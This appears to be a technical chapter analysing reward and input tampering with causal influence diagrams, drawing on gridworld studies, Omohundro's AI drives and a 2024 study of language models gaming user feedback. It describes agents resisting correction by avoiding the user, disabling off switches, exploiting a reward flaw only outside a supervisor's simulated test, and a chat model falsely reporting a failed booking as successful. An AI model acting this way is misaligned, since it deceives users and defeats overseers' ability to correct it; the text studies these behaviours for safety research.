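Tape on the lens makes it harder for the agent to find its way if it navigates with the same camera. The diagram represents this effect through the information link O₂ → A₂. A worse view leads to a worse second move, which lowers R₃. The agent then has a reason both to keep O₂ accurate and to falsify it.

When the agent and the reward function have separate cameras, the modeler draws an observation node for each. Only the agent's observation has a link to A₂, and only the reward function's observation has an arrow to R₂. The agent can falsify the reward function's observation without losing any information it needs.

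In an example with invented numbers, the agent can use its first move to tape one fake diamond over a lens, which adds 1 to both R₂ and R₃. A batch of five diamonds then arrives on the agent's left or right with equal probability, and the tape hides where it arrives. With its second move, the agent can push the whole batch into the goal area, but only if it chooses the correct side.

| Plan | R₂ | Expected R₃ | Expected total |
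|---|---|---|---|
| leave the lens clear, then push | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| tape the shared camera, then guess | 1 | 1 + 2.5 = 3.5 | 4.5 |
| tape the reward function's own camera, then push | 1 | 1 + 5 = 6 | 7 |

The agent does best by leaving the lens clear when there is one camera and by tampering when there are two. If the batch contains three diamonds instead of five, the totals are 3, 3.5 and 5, and the agent tampers with either one camera or two. The tampering path exists in both arrangements. The information link shows that tampering has a drawback when the camera is shared, but whether the drawback is large enough to deter the agent depends on the totals.

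Losing its sight often won't reduce an agent's reward. On the board with four fakes, an agent whose fakes already fill the goal area can't earn more reward by seeing clearly. It needs its sight only to get there, and the 2019 version of the paper suggests that it would benefit from scouting and memorizing the route before it covers the lens.

A capable agent might also add a second camera itself. Everitt and Hutter describe an agent that builds its own observation channel, uses it to follow the real world, and feeds made-up scenes to the original channel. They argue that an idealized agent would not consider this, because it searches only over policies that use its original observations and actions. They write that it is an open question whether practical systems have the same limit.

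### The delusion box

In the extreme case, the agent controls its input completely. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) models this with a *delusion box*, a device between the agent and its environment. The environment produces an observation oᵉ_t. As part of its action, the agent sends the box a program d_t, and it then receives o_t = d_t(oᵉ_t). The box initially passes observations through unchanged. In the influence diagram, d_t would be the value of Θᴼ_t, which the agent could set to anything.

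Ring and Orseau ask which of four idealized agents would use the box. The first is a reinforcement learner that receives its reward, between 0 and 1, as part of its observation. Let P be the probability the agent assigns to the box being real, and r̄ the reward it expects per step without using the box. Using the box is worth at least P × 1. Leaving it alone is worth at most P × r̄ + (1 − P) × 1, on the generous assumption that a world without a box would give the maximum reward. The agent therefore starts using the box by the time P exceeds 1/(2 − r̄). This threshold is 2/3 when r̄ = 0.5 and about 0.91 when r̄ = 0.9.

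This agent can overwrite the reward without changing the rest of the observation, so it stays as well informed as before. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2013) calls the agent's situation a precise analogy to the original wireheading experiment on rats. Both cases are closer to overwriting the memory cell that holds the reward than to taping over a camera.

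The second agent, which seeks a goal, is the better match for input tampering. It receives no reward signal. A fixed function of its observations assigns value once, when they show that it has reached the goal, and each step of delay halves that value. If reaching the goal takes ten steps but the shortest sequence of observations that would satisfy the function has three, the agent uses the box as soon as P exceeds 2³⁻¹⁰, or 1/128. The agent then replaces its real observations with ones that satisfy the function, which blinds it to its environment. This doesn't deter it, because no later observation can add value.

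The third agent gains utility by predicting its observations correctly, so it programs the box to produce a sequence that is easy to predict. Only the fourth, which seeks knowledge of its environment, avoids constant use of the box, because the box would keep it from learning about that environment. Ring and Orseau's arguments concern agents with unlimited computing power and are deliberately less rigorous than theorems. The arguments also leave out any danger to the agent. If the environment can damage its code, an agent may need accurate observations to survive, and the goal-seeking agent faces a conflict between watching for threats and deceiving itself.

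### Altering the function or a single observation

The 2018 report by Everitt and Hutter draws this part of the reward process in more detail. It has separate nodes for the observation function and the observation, each with its own corruption function. In the simplified notation used above for the reward function and the reward signal, the equations are:

observation function at t = C_obs-function(observation function at t − 1)

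observation at t = C_obs(output of the observation function at t)

When an agent alters the observation function, the change carries over to the next step, whereas altering a single observation, for example by inserting one forged image into the camera data, leaves the function unchanged. The 2021 diagram has only Θᴼ_t, so the modeler has to represent the forged image as a parameter that changes for one step and then changes back, the same workaround as for an overwritten memory cell.

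As with the reward signal, the distinction doesn't determine how long the damage lasts. If each reward depends only on the current image, a forged image with four diamonds gives a reward of 4 once. If the reward depends on the most recent view of the goal area, the forged image gives a reward of 4 at every step until the agent looks there again.

The 2018 observation function takes the whole state as its input, so it has the difficulty with the photograph. Everitt and Hutter avoid this by defining the observation loosely, so that it includes the part of the world that directly affects the information in the sensors. A photograph on the lens then counts as part of the observation. But they also count the colored tape that a factory robot puts up to make its reward function register the work as finished, and tape on a factory wall is hard to separate from any other change to the factory. Under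 the 2021 definition, the modeler can instead ask whether moving the real boxes still changes the input in the way the designers assumed.

### A falsified report and a hidden request

*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (Balogh, 2026) builds two small cases in a simulated world where people ask a neural network for water. At each step a request arrives with probability 0.5, and a request that goes unanswered for two steps counts as a lapse. The network earns reward from its own task. A separate *measure of acceptability* rates every action by its consequences for the person waiting and rules out actions that score too low.

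After training, the network gets a new action, "hide". This action gives the same reward as the fast version of the network's own task, leaves the person waiting and falsifies the evidence in one of two ways. In the first, the network still observes the person accurately, but the reported outcome of hiding is always "fine". In the second, the person disappears from the network's observation one step before the deadline, and the lapse is not recorded.

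Balogh compares a measure that learns from the reported outcomes with one that grades changes in the person's state. The first rated hiding as fully acceptable, and the network hid at virtually every step. The real rate of harm was 0.264 per step, twenty-two times the unavoidable level, while the reported rate was zero. In the second case, unobserved lapses made up 0.240 of the real harm. With the measure that grades state changes, harm stayed at the unavoidable level, because that measure counts it as a lapse when a request vanishes without the person getting water. Making "hide" available from the start of training changed neither result.

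Balogh calls both cases finite instances of input tampering. The description fits the hidden request well, since hiding changes how a thirsty person appears in the observation. It fits the falsified report less clearly, because the report leaves the observation of the person intact and corrupts the label that trains the measure, so it also resembles tampering with feedback. In both cases, the false evidence keeps the measure from ruling out a high-reward action, whereas fake diamonds raise the network's reward directly.

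Grading the person's state can also fail. If the network could make a thirsty person appear to have received water, a measure that relies on an observer would wrongly count the thirst as relieved. Balogh suggests that the evidence would then have to come from the person who asked for the water.

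## Which reward function scores each step, and who takes the later actions

A standard agent can gain by flipping a weight because the altered function determines its later rewards. If the reward function takes the whole board as input, designers can remove this gain without guarding the tile. They have the agent score its plans with the reward function in place when it decides, regardless of how later reward functions would score the same boards.

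### Two time indices on one reward

Once the reward function can change, the score of a plan depends on which board the function scores and on which version of the function does the scoring. Everitt and colleagues give each its own index:

R_t^k = R(S_t; Θᴿ_k)

The subscript is the time step of the board, and the superscript is the time step whose reward function scores it. R₃¹, for example, is the score that the initial reward function gives to the board at step 3. In the flipping example, the goal area starts with one rock in it, and the agent flips the rock weight before pushing the diamond in. The possible scores for that plan are:

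| Reward function (diamond weight, rock weight) | Board at step 2: one rock | Board at step 3: one rock, one diamond |
|---|---|---|
| Θᴿ₁ (+1, −1) | R₂¹ = −1 | R₃¹ = 0 |
| Θᴿ₂ (+1, +1) | R₂² = 1 | R₃² = 2 |
| Θᴿ₃ (+1, +1) | R₂³ = 1 | R₃³ = 2 |

In the standard agent's sum, both indices advance together. In the sum of a current-reward-function agent, the superscript stays at k, the time of the decision. With m as the last step, the two objectives are:

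standard agent: Σ R(S_t; Θᴿ_t), for t from k + 1 to m

current-reward-function agent: Σ R(S_t; Θᴿ_k), for t from k + 1 to m

The standard agent therefore scores the flipping plan at R₂² + R₃³ = 3, while the current-reward-function agent scores it at R₂¹ + R₃¹ = −1. Both agents score pushing the diamond in and then removing the rock at 0 + 1 = 1, because the weights never change, so the current-reward-function agent prefers this plan.

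Only the arrows from parameters to rewards change. The standard diagram has Θᴿ₂ → R₂ and Θᴿ₃ → R₃. For the first decision of a current-reward-function agent, the modeler replaces them with Θᴿ₁ → R₂¹ and Θᴿ₁ → R₃¹. The arrow A₁ → Θᴿ₂ stays because the tile still changes the reward parameters, but Θᴿ₂ no longer has an arrow to any reward that the first decision is meant to maximize. The agent would get more reward if Θᴿ₁ were easier to satisfy, but Θᴿ₁ is already fixed when the agent makes its first move.

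Everitt and colleagues trace this scoring rule to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that can rewrite any part of its own code once it has proved that the rewrite is useful. In *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), Hibbard quotes Schmidhuber's condition that a rewrite of the utility function must be useful "according to the present utility function". Hibbard similarly proves that an agent leaves its utility function unchanged if it modifies itself only when it expects a strict improvement.

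### One decision-maker per time step

At step 2, the agent reads the weights again. Its objective is now R₃² rather than R₃¹, and if the weights have changed, it may undo its own work. Everitt and colleagues describe an agent that spends several steps moving rocks into the goal area, then starts clearing them out to make room for diamonds because its reward function has changed. Such behavior is called *time-inconsistent*.

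A diagram with a single agent can't represent this, because a single agent maximizes the sum of all the utility nodes. Everitt and colleagues therefore assign each action to a different decision-maker, marked with its own color and superscript. A₁¹ is chosen to maximize R₂¹ + R₃¹, and A₂² is chosen to maximize R₃². The two decision-makers may be the same program on the same computer, and they count as different only because they have different objectives.

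The path test's exception for the agent's own later actions no longer covers A₂, which now serves another objective. For the first decision-maker, A₂ is like a colleague's action, and influencing it is a form of control. This makes one path through the reward parameter important:

A₁ → Θᴿ₂ → A₂ → S₃ → R₃¹

The first move affects the weights, which the second decision-maker reads through an information link before picking its move. That move changes the board, and the initial reward function scores the result. Changing the weights no longer affects how the first decision-maker scores a given board, but it can still affect the second move and therefore which board is scored.

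This influence is usually best used to keep the weights as they are, so that the second move serves the first decision-maker's objective. Omohundro argued on these grounds in *The basic AI drives* (2008) that almost all systems will protect their utility functions from modification. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), a transcript of a talk on the same paper, he imagines an agent that loves books until an arsonist gives it the goal of burning them. The agent would then work against its original goal, so it has reason to prevent the change beforehand.

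Omohundro allows three exceptions, which all arise because a utility function is physically stored somewhere. The function might refer to its own stored value. It might take up so much memory that deleting unused parts is worthwhile. Or an agent might adopt a preference for retaliating even when this harms it, and reveal that preference to deter others. In each case, changing the function can benefit the agent other than through its own next choice. Everitt and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that certain arrows are absent, and then conclude that preservation is the only instrumental goal the agent may have for its reward function. They use "preservation" loosely, so the new function may differ from the old one as long as every policy that is best for the second action under the new function is also best under the old one.

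The flipping example shows why the agent won't tamper, but flipping already loses there because it wastes a move, so the example doesn't show the motive to preserve the reward function. That motive appears when the weights start out wrong, at −1 for diamonds and +1 for rocks, and a user is available to correct them. The goal area again holds one rock, with a diamond nearby.

The agent finds the best first move by working backward. It determines what the second decision-maker would do under each possible setting of the weights, then scores the results with its own weights. After a visit to the user, the second decision-maker's weights favor diamonds over rocks, so it either pushes the diamond in or pushes the rock out. Either move raises its own score from −1 to 0 but lowers the score at step 3 under the initial weights from 1 to 0.

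| First move | What happens at the second move | Score by the initial weights, R₂¹ + R₃¹ |
|---|---|---|
| leave everything alone | nothing changes | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| visit the user | the diamond goes in or the rock goes out | 1 + 0 = 1 |
| flip the diamond weight | the diamond goes in | 1 + 0 = 1 |

The agent therefore avoids the user, and its motive for doing so has a value of 1. The board at step 2 is the same in all three rows, so the difference comes entirely from A₂.

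### Planning as if it kept control

An agent that anticipates its successor's choices in this way *considers* time-inconsistency. Designers can also build an agent that *ignores* it by planning, at every step, as if it will choose all later actions itself and keep pursuing its present objective. Everitt and colleagues take this idea from Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong's work on safely interruptible agents, which ignore the effect of interruptions on their later behavior.

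The modeler draws this objective by making three changes to the diagram with two decision-makers. The second action becomes the first decision-maker's later action, written A₂¹ instead of A₂². The modeler removes the information link from Θᴿ₂ to the second action, because the plan does not depend on the new weights. The board at step 3 gets a tilde, S̃₃, because it is the board that would result if the first decision-maker stayed in charge. The arrow A₁ → Θᴿ₂ remains, but no path leads from Θᴿ₂ to R₂¹ or R₃¹, so the agent has no instrumental goal to change the weights or to keep them.

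On the board with the wrong weights, this agent gives a score of 2 to all three first moves in the table: visiting the user, leaving everything alone and flipping the diamond weight. It assumes that after visiting the user it would still leave the rock where it is, and so collect 1 + 1. The agent therefore has no reason to seek or resist a correction, or to avoid stepping on the wrong tile.

*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) describes a way to turn a goal into one that accepts updates. Under the paper's conditions, an optimal policy for the new goal would also be optimal for the original goal if that goal were guaranteed to persist through every update sent by the designated channels. The agent therefore acts much as if no update will replace its goal, like the agent that ignores time-inconsistency. The paper also proves that, with a rich enough set of actions, every interruptible goal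 is non-consequentialist, meaning that the value it assigns to an action can't depend only on what the action brings about. Relatedly, the agent maximizes the score of S̃₃, where the tilde marks a board that may never exist.

### The verdicts in the gridworld

In the 2021 gridworld with the weight tiles and the user's tile, the initial weights wrongly reward rocks. Everitt and colleagues work out what an optimal agent of each type would do there:

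| Agent | Reward function that scores step t | Who chooses the later actions in the agent's plan | Optimal behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | the one in force at step t | the agent, with the same objective throughout | sets both weights to +1 and collects rocks and diamonds |
| Current-reward-function, considering time-inconsistency | the one in force at the decision | later decision-makers with their own reward functions | avoids the user and the weight tiles, and collects rocks |
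| Current-reward-function, ignoring time-inconsistency | the one in force at the decision | the agent, with its present reward function | neither avoids the user nor changes the weights, and collects diamonds |

The agent that considers time-inconsistency never touches a weight tile, but it avoids the user, which is also tampering. It collects the wrong objects because it keeps following its first reward function.

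The agent that ignores time-inconsistency does well partly because of the layout. The user stands directly below the agent's starting tile, so an agent heading for a rock passes the user and leaves with the right weights. The 2019 version of the paper notes that if a weight tile lay on the shortest route instead, the agent would walk over it, even though the flipped weight would reverse its later behavior.

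That version also has an example with higher stakes, in which an agent can start a diamond-making process that nobody will be able to stop. The user wants a million diamonds and any more would do the user harm, so after the millionth the user will try to change the reward function. An agent that ignores time-inconsistency starts the process anyway, because its present reward function rewards diamonds and it doesn't plan for the later correction. Designers who choose between the two types therefore have to weigh protecting the reward function from accidents against letting the user change it.

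In decision-theoretic terms, the designers make two separate choices. Scoring with Θᴿ_k instead of Θᴿ_t changes the agent's utility function, while considering or ignoring time-inconsistency changes its *outcome principle*, the rule for predicting which states follow from a policy.

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, had already compared the same combinations for an agent that can rewrite its own utility function at any step. Their *hedonistic* agent scores the future with future utility functions. They prove that it is optimal for this agent to install a function that gives everything the maximum score. In their example, a chess-playing agent finds a bug in the text interface and enters a command that sets its utility to 1 whatever happens on the board. After that, it only has to stop anyone from restoring the old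 function.

Their *ignorant* agent scores the future with its present function and assumes that its present policy will continue. It is indifferent to rewriting itself and may do so by accident. Their *realistic* agent also uses its present function but correctly predicts how its later selves will act. It does not use the command, because a later self that was always satisfied would win fewer games. Everitt, Filan and colleagues prove that every optimal realistic agent makes only harmless changes to itself, whereas Hibbard had shown only that there is an optimal agent that makes no changes. Their theorem covers only the situations the agent actually reaches, so a later policy could still act badly in others.

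This result assumes that the initial utility function is correct. If that function is wrong, the realistic agent will resist correction, like the agent that walks around the user. If its designers meant it to keep learning what to value, it has reason to turn itself into an agent that no longer learns. It also has reason to stop exploring if exploration lowers its expected utility.

### What happens and what the agent optimizes

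The diagram with A₂² shows what happens, including that the second decision-maker will act on whatever weights it finds. The diagram with A₂¹ and S̃₃ shows only the objective behind the first action. Both can describe the same agent on the same board. Changing the weights may greatly affect the board at step 3, though someone who reads the second diagram as a forecast will conclude that it can't. The missing path shows only that the agent has no motive to change the weights for the sake of that effect.

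The standard agent's diagram needs no such warning, because it shows both what happens and what the agent optimizes. For an agent that ignores time-inconsistency, the two differ by design. Everitt, Filan and colleagues point out that such an agent could have an accurate model of self-modification and still optimize the ignorant objective. It would know that the user's visit will change its behavior but ignore that change when comparing plans.

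In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, Langlois and Everitt (2021) show that ordinary learning algorithms can produce the same gap without anyone intending it. They study environments that sometimes replace the agent's chosen action, for example when a supervisor interrupts the agent. Their influence diagrams represent the causal structure that an algorithm optimizes, which they warn may differ from the structure that generates its data.

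The difference comes from how each algorithm estimates what follows an action. Q-learning assumes that the best available next action will follow, whether or not the agent can take it, so it learns values for a world without interruptions. Virtual Sarsa assumes an action drawn from the agent's own policy, with the same result. Empirical Sarsa uses the action actually taken next, so it takes later interruptions into account. Evolution strategies compare whole policies by the total reward they earned, so they account for every interruption.

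In one test environment, the agent chooses between doing a task in a simulation and doing it in reality, and with probability 0.1 it ends up in the other one. Completing the task gives a reward of 0 in the simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting a flaw in the reward function gives 1 in the simulation and 3 in reality. A supervisor tests every agent that enters reality by running its policy in the simulation. If the agent exploits the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent gets a reward of −3.

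Q-learning chose reality and tried to exploit the flaw everywhere. It optimized for a world without a supervisor, where this policy is worth 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8 per episode (ignoring discounting). In the actual environment, the supervisor caught it, and the policy was worth 0.9 × (−3) + 0.1 × 1 = −2.6. A diagram of Q-learning's objective explains why the agent chose this policy, but predicting the reward it received requires a diagram that includes the supervisor.

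Empirical Sarsa learned a policy that accounted for the abort and chose the simulation, where it could exploit the flaw unsupervised. Evolution strategies found the policy with the most reward. In the simulation, this policy completed the task without exploiting the flaw, but in reality it exploited the flaw, so the supervisor let it through. Each algorithm arrived at the same policy in all 100 of its training runs. Langlois and Everitt suggest that the agents that get less reward may be preferable, because their behavior makes the flaw obvious to the supervisor.

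Two further gridworlds show a drawback of each approach. In the first, a supervisor may stop the agent on its way to a goal unless the agent disables its off switch. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa left the switch alone, while Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies learned to disable it. In the second, the agent can drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its moves are random. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa drank it, because they ignore changes to their later actions whether a supervisor or the whisky causes them. Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies avoided it.

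The experimenter can partly avoid this trade-off by changing only how the model represents the whisky. Q-learning learns to avoid the whisky if the model records the action the agent chose and represents the stumble that follows as part of the world's response, rather than as somebody else taking the agent's later action.

### An experiment with two value functions

In 2019, Everitt, Kumar and Hutter compared a standard agent with a current-reward-function agent on the board with movable rule words, modeled on Baba Is You. They gave the current-reward-function agent *query access* to the reward function by telling it how the words set the reward, so it could determine which objects counted toward the reward at any moment.

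The agent learned two value functions, V_rock for the number of rocks in the goal area and V_diamond for the number of diamonds, and the current words determined which one it maximized. It did not plan by simulating futures. At the start it maximized V_diamond, so it had no reason to push the reward word onto rocks, because doing so would add no diamonds to the goal area. If it pushed the word by accident, it would switch to V_rock and start collecting rocks.

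The standard agent earned more observed reward but did much worse at collecting diamonds, so anyone who compared the agents by observed reward alone would have picked the wrong one. Everitt, Kumar and Hutter present both results as charts and give no numbers in the text.

Whether an agent with two value functions considers time-inconsistency depends on which later actions are used to calculate those functions. If V_diamond is calculated from the best next move for collecting diamonds, as in Q-learning, it leaves out the agent's later switch to rocks. If it is calculated from the moves the agent actually makes after the word has moved, it reflects the loss of diamonds caused by the switch, and the agent has a reason to keep the word in place.

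Query access matters because many agents that plan ahead learn to predict reward from the rewards they have received. Everitt and Hutter (2019) warn that this can look deceptively similar to scoring with the current reward function. An agent that wanders over the weight tiles a few times will receive some tampered rewards, and a good model will learn that stepping on those tiles increases reward. Using such a model restores the arrows Θᴿ₂ → R₂ and Θᴿ₃ → R₃ in the diagram.

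In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski try to make a learned model safe by screening the experiences the agent learns from. When a new experience brings an unexpected reward, their method trains two copies of the agent for the same number of updates, one with that experience and one without. It then predicts how each copy would behave and scores the predicted behavior with the current reward model and value function. The agent discards the experience if including it would lower the score.

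They tested the method on a version of the rocks-and-diamonds board where a switch changes the observed reward for a rock from −1 to +10. Over ten runs, the unprotected learner exploited the switch, while the protected learner eventually performed about as well as an agent trained on the true reward. The protected learner first needed experience from a board without the switch, because otherwise its reward model could not have distinguished progress from tampering.

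The method considers time-inconsistency, since it predicts how learning will change the agent's later behavior and evaluates that change by present standards. It therefore shares the drawback of the agent that walks around the user. If the first reward model were wrong, the method could reject the experience that would correct it.

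## User feedback as a node

The diagrams so far show a user's correction only as a change in the reward parameter, with no node for what the user told the system. Designers often train a reward function on people's ratings, demonstrations or corrections, and an agent that can influence this feedback can change its reward function without touching the program. Everitt and colleagues represent the feedback with the variable D_t, the *feedback data* a user supplies at time t to train the reward function. Between 2019 and 2021 they drew feedback in three ways.

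| Drawing | What determines the feedback | What scores the board at time t | Path from the first action through feedback to reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive reward modeling (2019) | S_t and Θᴿ_* | a parameter inferred from the feedback so far | A₁ → S₂ → D₂ → R₂ |
| Modifiable reward function (2021) | no separate node | Θᴿ_t, which the user and the agent can both change | A₁ → Θᴿ₂ → R₂ |
| Direct learning (both versions) | S_t and Θᴿ_* | Θᴿ_* itself | A₁ → S₂ → D₂ → A₂ → S₃ → R₃ |

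### The expert and the fool

In naive reward modeling, a reward model is a program that takes all the feedback received so far and returns a reward parameter. The method is naive because it treats every answer as accurate. The feedback depends on what the user wants, Θᴿ_*, but also on the state, because the state includes whom the agent has gone to ask.

Everitt and colleagues put two people on the rocks-and-diamonds board. An expert reports the user's preferences correctly, and a fool says that rocks and diamonds are both worth +1, whatever the user wants. Suppose there is one rock and one diamond, each independently worth +1 or −1 to the user with equal probability. The agent asks one person, then carries every object that person called good into the goal area. It receives a single reward at the end, and objects left outside add nothing to it.

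| True value of rock, diamond | Expert: observed reward | Expert: value to the user | Fool: observed reward | Fool: value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1, +1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| +1, −1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| −1, +1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| −1, −1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| Average | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

An agent that maximizes observed reward asks the fool rather than the expert. If we keep its moves the same but score them with the expert's answers, its average reward drops from 2 to 0, so all of the gain came through D₂.

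An appendix to the 2019 paper gives a different version. The user wants either rocks or diamonds, and the expert says which before the agent makes the first of its two moves. The fool always says "rock". Collecting a rock always succeeds, but a search for a diamond succeeds only a quarter of the time, and the agent earns 1 for each object that matches the latest answer. If the user wants diamonds, two searches have an expected reward of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. Asking the fool and then collecting a rock earns 1, so a standard agent does that. An agent whose reward depends correctly on Θᴿ_* assigns this plan a value of 0 and searches for diamonds.

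Here the fool helps the standard agent by replacing a hard task with an easier one, whereas on the board with one rock and one diamond he helps by approving of more objects. The agent would do better to look for diamonds if searches succeeded more than half the time, and visiting the fool would only waste a move if the user wanted rocks.

Language models have learned to exploit feedback in a similar way. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) trained a small chat model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one task, the model tried to book a ticket and the booking tool failed. The users couldn't see the failure and tended to give poor ratings when the model mentioned it, so the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded. In another task, the model acted as a therapist, and users told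 it about harmful urges. Even when only 2 percent of users would reward encouragement, the model learned to identify them from background cues and encourage them, while treating the others appropriately.

Williams and colleagues call this "feedback gaming", but it follows the path through the fool, A → S → D → R. The users in these experiments were themselves language models. Williams and colleagues argue only that a minority of real people might plausibly rate this way.

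Making the agent care only about its current step wouldn't remove the motive in the therapy task, where each conversation consists of a single reply. Farquhar and colleagues prove that such an agent still has an incentive to control the approval it receives for the current step.

### From three kinds of tampering to two

In 2021, Everitt and colleagues reclassified feedback tampering as a type of reward function tampering. They reasoned that rewriting the reward function and corrupting the feedback that trains it both have an undesirable influence on the implemented reward function.

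The 2019 and 2021 drawings are closely related. If feedback given at one step changes the reward function at the next, the modeler can remove D_t by summing over the possible answers d:

P(Θᴿ_{t+1} | Θᴿ_t, Θᴿ_*, S_t) = Σ_d P(d | S_t, Θᴿ_*) × P(Θᴿ_{t+1} | Θᴿ_t, d)

This is the 2021 update distribution for a step on which the agent doesn't alter the function directly. The sum works only if Θᴿ_t contains everything the reward model needs from earlier feedback. A reward model that follows the latest answer meets this condition. For one that averages all the answers, the modeler has to store the number of answers in Θᴿ_t as well as the average, because the next answer would change an average of +0.5 from four answers much more than the same average from four hundred.

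If the diagram omits the feedback node, there is no need to classify a forged wireless update as false feedback or altered code. Whether asking the fool counts as tampering depends on the intended-RF conditions. If the designers relied on the agent to consult only the expert, asking the fool violates them.

But the merged node doesn't show whether a fault is in the weights or the data, and the two need different repairs. Reinstalling the program repairs a flipped weight but doesn't undo the effect of a visit to the fool. After such a visit, retraining a fresh reward model on the stored answers gives the same wrong weights, because the fault is in the data. A diagram that includes D_t is more useful to an engineer who needs to know what to check or replace.

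### Feedback as evidence

In direct learning (called uninfluenceable reward modeling in the 2019 paper), the agent's reward depends on what the user wants rather than on the feedback. The reward at time t is R(S_t; Θᴿ_*). The agent can't observe Θᴿ_*, so it estimates Θᴿ_* from the feedback. As before, no arrow enters Θᴿ_*, an assumption that fails for users whose preferences change.

The feedback can now affect reward only by helping the agent choose later actions, as in D₂ → A₂ → S₃ → R₃. Those actions serve the same objective as the first one because Θᴿ_* does not change. The path test's exception for the agent's own later actions therefore applies, and the agent's only reason to influence D₂ is to make it more informative about Θᴿ_*. This assumes that the data have no other effect on the world.

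This agent learns nothing from the fool's answers on the board with one rock and one diamond. Both objects still have an expected value of 0 after the fool answers, so asking the fool is worth 0, while asking the expert is worth 1.

The same reasoning applies to less extreme cases. Suppose a flatterer approves of every good object and half of the bad ones. A naive agent takes his answers at face value, which gives an average observed reward of 1.5, so it prefers him to the expert. A direct-learning agent that knows his habits concludes that an object he approves of has a 2/3 chance of being good. It expects a total reward of 0.5 from asking him, so it asks the expert instead.

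The agent can't gain by steering its own beliefs because of a general property of Bayesian updating, the standard rule for revising probabilities in light of evidence. Before the agent asks anyone, the probability that the rock is good is 1/2. The expert's answer will change it to 1 or to 0 with equal probability, which averages 1/2. The fool's answer will leave it at 1/2. In general, let θ be a possible value of Θᴿ_*, d everything the agent might observe, and π its policy:

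Σ_d P(d | π) × P(θ | d, π) = Σ_d P(θ, d | π) = P(θ)

The last step holds because no action affects Θᴿ_*, so its probability can't depend on the policy. The agent can choose how much it learns, but it can't plan to become more confident, on average, that the rock is good.

A naive agent can gain from the fool because it uses separate models to predict and interpret his answer. Its world model correctly predicts that he will approve of everything, but its reward model still treats his approval as new information. In direct learning, the agent uses a single probability distribution for both prediction and interpretation, so an answer it can predict with certainty doesn't change its beliefs.

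### Specifying what tampered feedback looks like

The protection depends on the *likelihood*, P(D_t | S_t, Θᴿ_*), which is the probability of each answer given the state and what the user wants. The designer must specify it, even for states in which the agent has tampered with the feedback. The agent can't learn it from experience because it never observes Θᴿ_* or the resulting rewards. Even after hearing the fool a thousand times, it would know what he says but couldn't compare his answers with what the user wants.

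One proposal is to assume that users are *Boltzmann-rational*, meaning that they choose better options more often than worse ones. Everitt and colleagues point out that corrupted feedback need not follow this pattern. For example, a message forged by the agent isn't a choice by the user.

Suppose the designer mistakenly gives the fool the same likelihood as the expert. The agent expects to gain 1 from asking either, so if it has time for only one, it asks whoever is closer. If that is the fool, the agent becomes certain that both objects are good and carries both in, which is worth 0 to the user on average. If it has time to ask both, it may average their answers. The user still loses even though the agent has no incentive to mislead itself.

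A wrong likelihood can also make the agent ignore a genuine correction because it judges the correction uninformative. The 2019 paper therefore suggests making the likelihood modifiable and having the agent ignore the effect of changes to it, so that the agent won't resist a repair. Even with a correct likelihood, the agent might cause harm in seeking more informative feedback, for example by forcefully interrogating the user.

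### Riggable and influenceable learning

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies the same problem with a different formalism. An agent takes actions and receives observations, which together form a history h. A *learning process* ρ assigns a probability to each possible reward function R, written P(R | h, ρ). The agent's policy affects the history, and the history determines these probabilities, so the agent may be able to influence which reward function it learns.

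This graph can be converted into naive reward modeling by splitting each observation into a state S and feedback data D. If ρ uses only the data and R scores only the states, ρ acts as the reward model. The user's preferences Θᴿ_* have no node in this formalism. The agent can't observe them directly, so they are part of the unknown environment μ.

A learning process is *uninfluenceable* if the reward function depends only on facts about the environment, by way of a fixed rule η:

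P(R | h, ρ) = Σ_μ P(R | η, μ) × P(μ | h)

The agent then learns about its reward function only by learning which environment it is in. If no such rule exists, the process is *influenceable*. The graph for the uninfluenceable case closely resembles the one for direct learning, with μ and η together replacing the environment and Θᴿ_*. The individual parts don't match, because μ already includes what each person would say if asked, and η only converts such facts into a reward function.

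This difference reflects a disagreement about what the modeler can assume. In direct learning, the modeler assumes that there is a fact about what the user wants and gives that fact a node. *Learning and manipulating learning*, a post introducing the 2020 paper, argues that observable facts alone don't establish preferences, so designers have to make assumptions that connect the two.

A learning process is *riggable* if the agent's policy can change the reward function the agent expects to end up with on average. Armstrong and colleagues liken this to having an incentive for feedback tampering. In the post's example, a hidden coin determines the reward function. Looking at the coin makes the agent certain of its reward function but doesn't change the average over the two possible results. If the agent can set the coin to heads, it can choose its reward function, so the process is riggable.

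The paper's main example is a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and treats the answer as final. Being a banker brings a reward of 10, and being a doctor brings 1. The classification depends on what the child believes about the parents.

| What the parents would say | Chance of "banker" if the child asks the mother | Chance of "banker" if the child asks the father | Learning process |
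|---|---|---|---|
| the same answer, either one equally likely | 1/2 | 1/2 | uninfluenceable |
| independent answers, either one equally likely | 1/2 | 1/2 | unriggable but influenceable |
| the mother "banker", the father "doctor" | 1 | 0 | riggable |

If the parents answer independently, the child can't push the average toward banking. But in a world where the parents disagree, which parent the child asks determines the career, so no rule based on the world alone could reproduce the result. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but this case shows that an unriggable process can still be influenceable.

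The expert-and-fool example is riggable if the agent takes feedback at face value, because the average weights are 0 and 0 after asking the expert but +1 and +1 after asking the fool. If a guesser who flips a coin for each object replaces the fool, the average weights are 0 and 0 whomever the agent asks, so the process is unriggable. The agent then has no reason to prefer the bad source, but it is indifferent between the two because both give an observed reward of 1, even though the expert's answers are worth 1 to the user and the guesser's are worth 0.

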